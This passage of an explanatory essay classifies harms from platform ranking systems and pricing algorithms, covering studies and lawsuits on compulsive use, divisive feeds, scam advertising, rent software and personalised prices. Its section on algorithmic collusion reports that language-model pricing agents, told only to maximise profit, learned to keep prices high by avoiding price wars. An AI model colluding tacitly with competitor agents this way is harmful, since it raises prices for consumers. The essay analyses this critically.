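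In the story, X-corp's system has also learned to make users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve, which is hard to reconcile with indifference. If those problems were guaranteed to arise under the old settings, the system would gain nothing from the new ones, so under the test of Ward and colleagues the problems are a means to growth. The system may intend them without X-corp's managers knowing, which is perhaps why Critch and Russell treat the company as indifferent. But managers who understood what caused the growth, and kept the settings for that reason, would be closer to Foot's gravediggers than to her merchants.

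## Which platform harms fit which notion

Real platforms do not publish how much each ranking is worth to each party, so to classify one of their harms, we need evidence that people are worse off, that the platform caused this, and that its managers knew. The evidence is rarely equally good on all three points. Much more is public about what Meta knew of scam advertising than about how much the victims lost. Economists have measured how much people lose by being left out of a popular app, but their work does not show what the app's managers thought.

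### Compulsive use

Infinite scroll, autoplay and frequent notifications remove moments when a user might decide to stop. In the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, these features let the impulsive system 1 control the user's behavior for longer.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much use comes from weak self-control. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set themselves daily limits, which took effect the next day. Someone with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a limit, but the people who could set them spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on these apps over 12 weeks.

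The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, and still 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks afterwards, so use is partly a habit. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps, so they seem to have been only partly aware of the problem.

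Allcott and colleagues fitted these results with a model in which temptation makes an app more attractive at the moment of use than it looks beforehand. They estimate that people would use the apps 31% less without temptation. This is about twice the effect of the limits, partly because people could loosen their limits and partly because using an app less today weakens the habit tomorrow.

The 31% is a share of time, so it does not measure how much harm the unwanted minutes do. A larger experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), comes closer. It compared people paid to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who deactivated for only one week. An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations among 19,857 Facebook users and by 0.041 among 15,585 Instagram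 users. An improvement of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

The average harm can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. If all of the improvement on Facebook came from 5% of users, each of them would have gained 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect. An exploratory analysis suggests that the effect of Instagram came mainly from women under 25. But the participants were adults, and most of the lawsuits concern children.

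### The case of K.G.M.

The first of these lawsuits to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., who began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms. It also found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the punitive damages was $2.1 million and YouTube's was $900,000 (Law360, 2026, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*).

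Her lawyers focused on design because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields companies from liability for what their users post. They blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The jurors had to disregard the content of the posts, so the case came unusually close to the question of what a platform's objective rewards.

The companies mainly disputed what had caused her problems. Meta pointed to abuse at home and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is more like television than a social network, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. To establish causation, the jury only had to find that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in her harm, which could be true even if most of her suffering came from elsewhere.

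California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and the jury found malice. Section 3294 of the state's Civil Code defines malice more broadly than everyday usage does. The defendant must either have intended to injure the plaintiff or have engaged in "despicable conduct" with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Under the state's standard jury instructions, a defendant shows this disregard if it is aware of the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them.

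A jury can therefore find malice without believing that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to hurt a child. The definition's second branch is closest to recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*, and it fits a harm, or at least a serious risk of harm, that a firm accepts. The plaintiff must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. Against a company, she must also connect the malice to an officer, director or managing agent. This requirement is one answer to the problem of scattered knowledge, since what a junior engineer knows is not enough.

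The evidence of knowledge came largely from inside the companies. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes a Meta document stating that to "win big with teens", the company had to "bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. These two documents show that Meta wanted young users and knew it had them, but not that it knew it was harming them. K.G.M.'s lawyer told the jury that other internal documents showed Meta knew about the harm.

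Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked in reply why people would keep using a product if they felt they were not having a good experience. But people may keep returning to an app that is better than nothing and still spend too long on it, like the user in the video feed example. The experiment with self-set limits suggests this happens often enough to matter.

The verdict still stands after the trial judge refused to order a new trial in June, but both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August, in a separate group of cases, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 may be a defence to liability but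 does not give Meta immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The court did not decide whether the defence would succeed.

Most of the later cases have ended in settlements, which do not establish what caused a harm or who knew about it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle the claims of nearly every US state, ending a federal trial in Oakland. The deal also sets default time limits for teenagers and turns off features such as "like" counts, the Times Republican's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) reports. The judge approved a $17.1 billion agreement with 29 of the states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

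A second Los Angeles trial did not get past jury selection. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap ended the case by settling with both plaintiffs on 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). In New Mexico, a jury found Meta liable for harms to children in a case about sexual predators and misleading statements on safety. The penalties there have reached $942 million (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026).

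When an adult scrolls for longer than she wants, the loss is mainly an internality, meaning a harm she does to herself and fails to weigh. It is also a negative side effect, because the system's objective omits her well-being. But the objective rewards the extra viewing, so the system is doing what its owner built it to do when it keeps her watching.

"Internality" fits K.G.M. less well. A six-year-old can't be expected to weigh the long-term harms of a video app and is hardly one of Meade's "fully consenting parties", so the harm to K.G.M. might count as an externality under his broad definition. School districts are also suing, and they are third parties in a more ordinary sense. Subject to the appeals, the jury's finding supports the claim that the companies accepted the harm. But the finding concerns one woman and does not establish that Meta or YouTube knowingly harmed every user who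 spends too long on their platforms.

### Divisive content

Hostile posts attract replies and shares, so a system that predicts engagement will tend to rank them highly even if nobody at the company favours them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm did this. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the top tweets from each of 806 users' personalised feeds, along with the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets.

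Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The algorithm therefore made the feed more hostile, but the chronological feed was already quite hostile, and its tweets came from accounts users had chosen to follow.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets overall, but not its selection of political tweets, which also made them feel worse about their political opponents. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because people wanted to see less of the other side.

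An audit like this compares what people see, but to learn how the feed affects them, researchers have to change it. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in an earlier study with Meta, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and detected no effect on polarisation, although those users spent much less time on the platforms.

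In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts on X (formerly Twitter) that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the United States.

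In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found no effect on hostility between parties, but people who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to.

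| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Chronological order | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | More or fewer hostile posts | About 2 points out of 100 in each direction |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Algorithm on or off | None detected |
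| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on three platforms | Five alternative rankings | Reduced by about 0.03 standard deviations |

The experiments changed different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. A chronological feed changes many things. On Facebook, for example, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the hostile posts. Their result shows that such posts can affect people, while the other experiments suggest that the choice of ranking has small effects on hostility over weeks or months.

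A more serious limitation of all four experiments is that they can miss most of an externality, even a large one. They change some people's feeds and compare those people with everyone else. Suppose politicians also learn from engagement ranking that insults get attention, or the ranking makes a user's relatives harder to talk to. People in the comparison group live with the same politicians, and many have similar relatives, so the harm affects both groups and does not show up in the difference between them.

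Studies of whole places can find harms to third parties, though they are less able to isolate the cause. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examined attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook more, and this link largely disappeared during local internet and Facebook outages. But the study concerns the platform as a whole, so it cannot show whether a different ranking would have prevented any of the attacks.

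Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook tried to make its platform a healthier place. It got angrier instead*, described internal memos that gave Facebook's managers some warning about a 2018 change that put more weight on comments and shares. A team of company data scientists wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. Staff proposed corrections. Zuckerberg approved some for posts on politics and health, but resisted extending them if they would noticeably reduce engagement. The company replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it does not show that the change had no effect.

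Hostility is a negative side effect in the technical sense, since the ranking rewards reactions without accounting for their consequences. Any hostility that reaches non-users is an externality, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than popular accounts suggest. The evidence that the firm accepted the harm concerns only the 2018 change. After the memos, managers knew at least that corrections were available and that they had chosen not to use them everywhere, which looks more like consciously accepting a risk than being certain of harm.

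### People who stay off a platform

Leaving a popular app may mean missing invitations, jokes and news that everyone else has seen. The usual way to value an app is to measure how much a person would need to be paid to give it up. This counts the whole sum as a benefit of the app, even if part of it reflects the fear of being left out.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two by asking more than 1,000 American college students two questions. The first was how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. The second was how much a deactivation that included the other students would be worth to them. Some answers had real consequences, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

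| Average per person for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user asks for to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Implied cost to a user of being off while others are on | $87 | $57 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for everyone else to leave | $67 | $39 |

The third row follows from the first two. The average user in this study keeps using TikTok even though she would pay $28 for nobody to be on it. Being off it alone would be $59 worse for her than using it as now, and therefore $87 worse than nobody being on it.

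At least some of the harm comes from other people's use. People often ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which may inflate the $59, but this doesn't explain why users would pay anything to make the app disappear. Self-control might explain part of that, because a user who can't stop scrolling may welcome a ban that covers her too. But it doesn't explain the $67 and $39 from non-users, who have no scrolling to give up.

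The sums are students' predictions about four weeks without the apps, and living without them for years might be easier or harder than they expect. Older people with fewer friends on TikTok may also answer differently. Still, the study changes how to read the running example. Its user gets 4 from ranking B relative to "having no feed", which could mean that she alone has no feed or that nobody does. The platform benefits her on the first baseline, but on the second it may harm her even though she opens it every day.

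This harm is the clearest externality of the four. A student without an account has not agreed to anything, and nobody compensates her. The immediate cause is the combined choices of other students, each of whom does little damage alone. A user can also be harmed this way, because she is a party to her own use of the app but a third party to her friends' use.

The loss to non-users fits the notion of a side effect less well. The platform's objective omits this loss, but much of it would remain if the company switched off its ranking system, as long as people's friends stayed on the platform. The experiment measured the value of the whole app and did not compare rankings, so it can't show how much any AI system contributes to the loss.

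It also doesn't show that the companies intended or accepted the loss. They stand to gain from it, because people who dread being left out are more likely to join. A manager who added a feature to make people worse off for staying away would intend that harm as a means of getting them to join, whereas one who merely noticed this effect would have accepted it. Meta's plan to "bring them in as tweens" shows an interest in recruiting children early, but it doesn't show whether the company intended the harm, accepted it, or did neither.

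### Scam advertising

Meta sells advertising space through automated auctions. Its systems choose which users see each advertisement and estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to internal documents that Horwitz described for Reuters in November 2025 in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It still ran advertisements from suspected fraudsters below that threshold, but charged them more.

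If the scores are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90% are frauds. Banning all ten would wrongly exclude one honest advertiser, while the threshold lets all ten keep advertising. A high threshold has some justification, since a wrongly banned shop may lose its main source of customers, but the harm it causes falls mostly on users. The personalisation system also tended to show people who clicked on a scam more ads like it, presumably because it treated the click as a sign of interest.

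The higher price resembles a tax on a harmful activity, except that the firm showing the advertisements keeps the money. Meta said the aim was to make scams less competitive in the auctions, and that in its tests the policy reduced scam reports and, slightly, its revenue. The price may well deter some fraudsters, but it also means Meta earns more from each suspicious advertisement that still runs.

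According to the documents, Meta estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day, more than four for each daily user of its apps. These higher-risk advertisements brought in about $7 billion a year.

None of these figures measures what the victims lost, because many people ignore a fraudulent advertisement while others lose their savings to one. The closest evidence is an estimate by Meta's safety staff that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. "Involved" is vague, and some of those victims would have met a scammer elsewhere. Still, advertisements on this scale, aimed at people likely to respond, very likely caused some additional losses.

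What Meta knew is much better documented. According to Reuters, one document put Meta's revenue from scam advertisements with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, which would almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million, or roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion.

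Meta replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. It called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive, saying that the estimate counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a better figure. It also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Its internal plans did include reducing the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and about 6% a year later. So Meta was acting on the problem, but it considered the revenue from scams when deciding how fast to act.

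California's Santa Clara County sued Meta in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to do so. Meta called Rhode Island's lawsuit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). At the estimated rate, Meta showed users a hundred times as many in a single day, though the comparison is imperfect because each advertisement can appear many times.

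Rhode Island's lawsuit accuses Meta of actively helping advertisers as well as failing to remove scams. According to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, Meta helped advertisers design their advertisements and used its data to help them find the users most likely to respond. The state may be stressing this help partly because of Section 230, since a company that helps create an advertisement has a weaker argument that it is somebody else's content. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

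A user who loses money to a scam advertisement is Meta's counterparty, but she is a third party to the sale of the advertisement. The sale benefits Meta and the fraudster at her expense, so her loss is an externality in Pigou's original sense. It is also a side effect of a system that maximises revenue without counting victims' losses. But Meta had measured the problem, priced it and budgeted for it, which is the most distinctive feature of this case and isn't covered by either term.

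If the Reuters account is accurate, scam losses are the best-supported example of an accepted harm among the four. With billions of such advertisements a day, managers could be practically certain that somebody would be defrauded, even if they were unsure about any particular advertiser. It is less plausible that Meta intended the losses. Under the test of Ward and colleagues, an effect is intended if guaranteeing it would remove the reason for the action. If the losses were guaranteed, Meta would still have a reason to run the advertisements, because it earns money only when fraudsters buy them. But fraudsters can afford to keep buying only because some users lose money, so the losses are more closely tied to Meta's revenue than political hostility is to the revenue from a feed.

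### One platform, several notions

One platform can produce an internality, an externality and an accepted harm at the same time. Suppose a student spends 100 minutes a day on Instagram. If she resembles the average participant in *Digital Addiction*, about 31 of those minutes come from weak self-control, and any loss from them is an internality. Her activity also makes staying off the app slightly worse for her classmates, which is an externality. If Meta's managers know about either loss and keep the features that cause it, they have accepted that loss. Acceptance describes what the managers know and choose, so it does not add another loss to the total.

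The internality and the externality can also each make the other harder to remedy. If the student sets herself a strict limit, she recovers some of the 31 minutes but may miss what her friends are doing. The more the group relies on Instagram, the more she stands to miss. A personal limit is therefore a better remedy for someone whose friends don't use the app much, but such a person is probably under less pressure to overuse it.

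A limit that applies to the whole group avoids much of this conflict, because nobody falls behind by keeping to it. The default time limits in Meta's settlement with the states might work this way for teenagers if most of them leave the limits on. But they may also move to another app together and would then face the same pressure there. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns to regulate technology companies, told the Associated Press that the protections need to be permanent and apply to every platform, which only Congress can require.

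## Which pricing harms fit which notion

A platform earns money from long viewing sessions, but nothing extra from the hostility they cause. An overcharge is different because the seller receives each extra dollar the customer pays. This makes a high price an unusual kind of harm that is hard to fit to any of the three notions.

### An overcharge in numbers

Suppose each buyer wants one unit of a product, 100 − p people buy it when the price is p dollars, and each unit costs the sellers $20. If competition lowers the price to cost, the sellers sell 80 units at $20 each. Each buyer's surplus is the most they would have paid minus the price. It ranges from $80 for the buyer willing to pay the most down to $0 for the last buyer, so it averages $40 and totals $3,200.

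If the sellers act together instead, they choose the price that maximises their joint profit, (p − 20)(100 − p), which is 60.

| | Price of 20 | Price of 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
| Total | 3,200 | 2,400 | −800 |

The 40 people who still buy each pay 40 more, which gives the sellers their 1,600. Under the intention test of Ward and colleagues, this overcharge is a means to profit. If those 40 people were certain to pay 60 anyway, the sellers would lose nothing by offering everyone else a price of 20. The overcharge isn't a side effect, because the sellers' objective includes every dollar of it. It also isn't an externality in the narrow sense, because the people who pay it are parties to the sale. It does work through a price, like a pecuniary externality, but the theorem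 that such effects don't reduce efficiency assumes that no seller can set the price.

The remaining 800 is harder to classify. It is the surplus lost by the 40 people who would have bought at 20 but won't buy at 60, and nobody gains it. The sellers' objective omits this loss, and they don't need it to happen. They would sell at 45 to someone who values the product at 50 if they could do it without cutting the price for everyone else. So the 800 is a side effect in both the engineer's and the philosopher's sense, and sellers who understand their market accept it. But it is not much like factory smoke, because the people who bear it have lost only a purchase they wanted to make. They are closer to rejected loan applicants than to the factory's neighbours.

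The usual remedy for a side effect also works badly here. Suppose a designer subtracts buyers' losses from the sellers' objective with a weight of β. The best price for the sellers is then

p = (120 − 100β) / (2 − β)

In the video feed, a weight just above one third changed the ranking. In the pricing case, a weight β of one half lowers the price only to about 47. When β is 1, the price falls to 20 and the sellers earn nothing. Most of the harm is money that the sellers take as profit, so a small correction cannot remove the harm and keep the profit.

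### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two sellers who share the market at a price of 60 earn 800 each per period. Either could cut its price to 59, take all 41 buyers and earn 1,599, but only until the other responded. If the other then sold at cost for one period, the price cutter would lose what it had gained, and if the other did so for two periods, the price cutter would be clearly worse off. The sellers don't need an agreement to stay at 60 if each expects this response from the other.

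Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can end up in this position on their own. The programs used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action will eventually earn in each situation. They repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market and consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. They kept prices up with a phase of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness was "still difficult to assess". Programs of this kind need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them, which were good reasons to doubt that the risk was serious.

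Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent built on GPT-4 and had the firms compete for 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation or what kind of competitor it faced. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

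Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested. One prompt repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The first led to substantially higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Few managers would find either wording suspicious. Fish and colleagues later found that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

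They also looked for the cause in the agents' notes, where price wars nearly always appeared as something to avoid. The researchers then reset the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent went on to set substantially higher prices, so the notes were affecting its behaviour.

If a competitor were certain to keep its price at 60, an agent would do better by undercutting it. An agent that holds back because it fears retaliation is therefore keeping its competitor's price high as a means to profit. The agent may intend the high prices, in Ward and colleagues' sense, even if nobody at the firm does. Fish and colleagues cite research in which human managers with strong cognitive skills also preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers tended to undercut.

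Collusion of this kind can be fragile. In the experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents that cared about future profit raised prices by 22%. Three raised them by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. The drop at four and five fits the arithmetic above. Five sellers earn 320 each at a price of 60, so one that undercuts gains 1,279. The others then need to sell at cost for about four periods, instead of one, to cancel that gain. Agents that cared only about immediate profit priced competitively, and so did language models paired with Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted despite some differences between the firms' agents, so it probably matters how different the agents are.

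The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers used adoption decisions at company headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

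Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins, the gap between price and cost, only at stations with a local competitor. If the software had simply been better at predicting what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. In a 2020 version of the study, they reported that in areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. Margins are a small part of the price of petrol, so the price drivers paid would have risen by a much smaller percentage. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, concluded that adoption "may have softened competition". The study measures prices, so it cannot show whether the programs punished price cuts or what the stations' owners expected.

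If nobody planned the higher margins, they are an accident in the sense that no one expected them, but an owner is unlikely to want them corrected. The owner is more likely to see profits rise, not ask why, and keep the software. A manager could also test several prompts and keep the most profitable one, unknowingly selecting for collusion.

American antitrust law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors and does not prohibit high prices as such, so a firm may have broken no law if its agent learned by itself to avoid price wars. But prosecutors have signalled that ignorance will be a poor excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

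### Rent-setting software and landlords' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it. They mainly alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents, which the software used to recommend prices to all of them. The Justice Department also alleged that the software had features designed to limit rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the company also used several strategies to get managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

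In these allegations, people designed the features and ran the meetings, unlike the case where two programs learn to avoid a price war. According to the complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2024), a RealPage executive saw "greater good in everybody succeeding versus essentially trying to compete against one another". If the allegations are true, higher rents were the purpose of the arrangement, and tenants' overpayments were an intended harm in the same sense as the 1,600 in the example.

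RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit". A more innocent reason to want competitors' data is that it helps a landlord predict demand. The two motives would differ if competitors' rents were certain to stay high, because a landlord who wanted a forecast would still find the data useful, but one who wanted help in avoiding competition would not need it. A feature that limits rent cuts is harder to explain as forecasting, although RealPage could argue that it stops staff from giving needless discounts.

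No court has decided which explanation is right. The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no financial penalty (Real Estate News, 2025, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*), and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no admission and no ruling on the facts.

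Tenants filed their own lawsuits, and about 40 landlords and property managers agreed to settle for $359,925,000. The companies deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved these settlements in October 2026. One landlord, LivCor, also agreed to pay a group of states $7 million, without any finding or admission of wrongdoing (Colorado Attorney General, *LivCor Consent Judgment*, 2026).

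The states' lawsuit against RealPage continues after a court refused to dismiss it in the autumn of 2026. The ruling means that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if proved, but the states still have to prove it. The District of Columbia's separate case also continues, but the judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

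The federal settlement restricts the software's data but doesn't change its objective. The software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data once it is at least 12 months old, but the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases. Landlords can still use the software to earn as much as possible, as long as each does so alone. This is a sensible remedy for an overcharge, because competition was supposed to protect tenants even if no landlord wanted lower rents.

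New York's broader rule prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked it. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech and found that RealPage was likely to win, but called the decision a "close call". New York has asked the court to reconsider, which RealPage opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

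The tenants' settlement covers only people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software. If the landlords of those buildings did raise rents together, some tenants would have looked elsewhere, and other landlords could then have charged more too. Tenants of those other landlords would be third parties to the arrangement, and the settlement pays them nothing. It would also pay nothing to people who could not afford a flat that then stood empty. Their loss corresponds to the 800 in the example.

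### Personalised prices and price tests

The sellers in the example lose 40 sales at a price of 60 because they charge everyone the same. A seller that knows what each customer would pay can earn more. The table below uses the same demand and cost but assumes the seller can sort buyers by how much they value the product.

| Prices charged | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Surplus nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|
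| 60 to everyone | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 60, with a coupon price of 40 for people who would not pay 60 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 80, 60 or 40, depending on the buyer | 2,400 | 600 | 200 |
| The most that each buyer would pay | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the best case for personalised prices. Twenty more people buy, nobody pays more than before, and the seller earns 400 more. The law firm Steptoe makes this argument using the example of a store that sends a coupon to a customer who has not bought a product for several months. If the coupon works, it creates a sale that benefits both sides.

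In the third row, the seller uses the same technique to charge the keenest buyers more. The 20 people who pay 40 still gain, but buyers as a group gain 600 instead of 800. In the last row, the seller has eliminated the waste and left buyers with no gain. A regulator that cared only about the total would prefer the last row to all the others, so efficiency is a weak defence against the complaint that customers are paying too much.

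The seller's intent also differs between the rows. In the second row, the seller uses data to reach people it would otherwise have priced out, which reduces the only harm that was plausibly a side effect. In the third, the seller charges the keenest buyers more in order to profit, as in ordinary overcharging, but it now chooses who pays the higher price.

American states have mostly tried to allow personalised discounts and ban personalised surcharges. New York went first, with a law passed in May 2025 that requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has personalised a price, according to California Insider. Maryland followed with a law that, since 1 October 2026, has forbidden certain food retailers and delivery services to charge an individual shopper more, whether through dynamic pricing or on the basis of personal data, according to Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State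 Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026). Connecticut passed a law that covers a wider range of retailers. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) reports that New Jersey's governor signed a law on grocery pricing in July. That law exempts discounts, promotional prices and loyalty benefits, according to the trade association ICSC.

Colorado's governor, however, vetoed a bill that covered wages as well as prices, according to Inside Privacy's *Dynamic Pricing*. New York's legislature passed a wider ban in June 2026, but a September review by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, still described it as a bill. New York City's council approved its own ban in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. Devlin thinks the ruling on New York's rent law could threaten some of these measures,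 because many of them also restrict prices that software recommends.

A law that exempts discounts depends on a baseline price, which the store can raise. Suppose a store raises its list price to 80 and uses personal data to offer some customers 60 and others 40. Every personalised price is now a discount, yet customers pay exactly what they pay in the third row. Lawmakers can narrow this loophole by exempting only broadly available discounts. Many of the state bills do this, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. But whether a customer has received a discount or escaped a surcharge still depends on what the store would have charged without the data, and only the store is likely to know that.

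The best-known American case concerns Instacart, a grocery delivery company. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which hundreds of volunteers checked the same products from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said that these were randomised tests that did not use personal data, and it ended them later that month. The investigation did not show that Instacart had charged particular people more because of who they were.

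A seller uses a random price test to learn about demand, which is a different purpose from personalising prices. In the example, a seller that charges 70 earns 1,500. If it tries 60 on a random half of its customers, it will find that the lower price earns more, and everyone will soon pay less. A seller that starts at 50 also earns 1,500, but testing 60 will lead it to raise its price. So price tests can help or hurt customers in the long run, depending on the starting price. During the test, the customers who get the higher price pay for the seller's information without knowing it. A law that restricts the use of personal data may not apply to these tests, because assigning prices at random uses no personal data.

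### Surge pricing in an emergency

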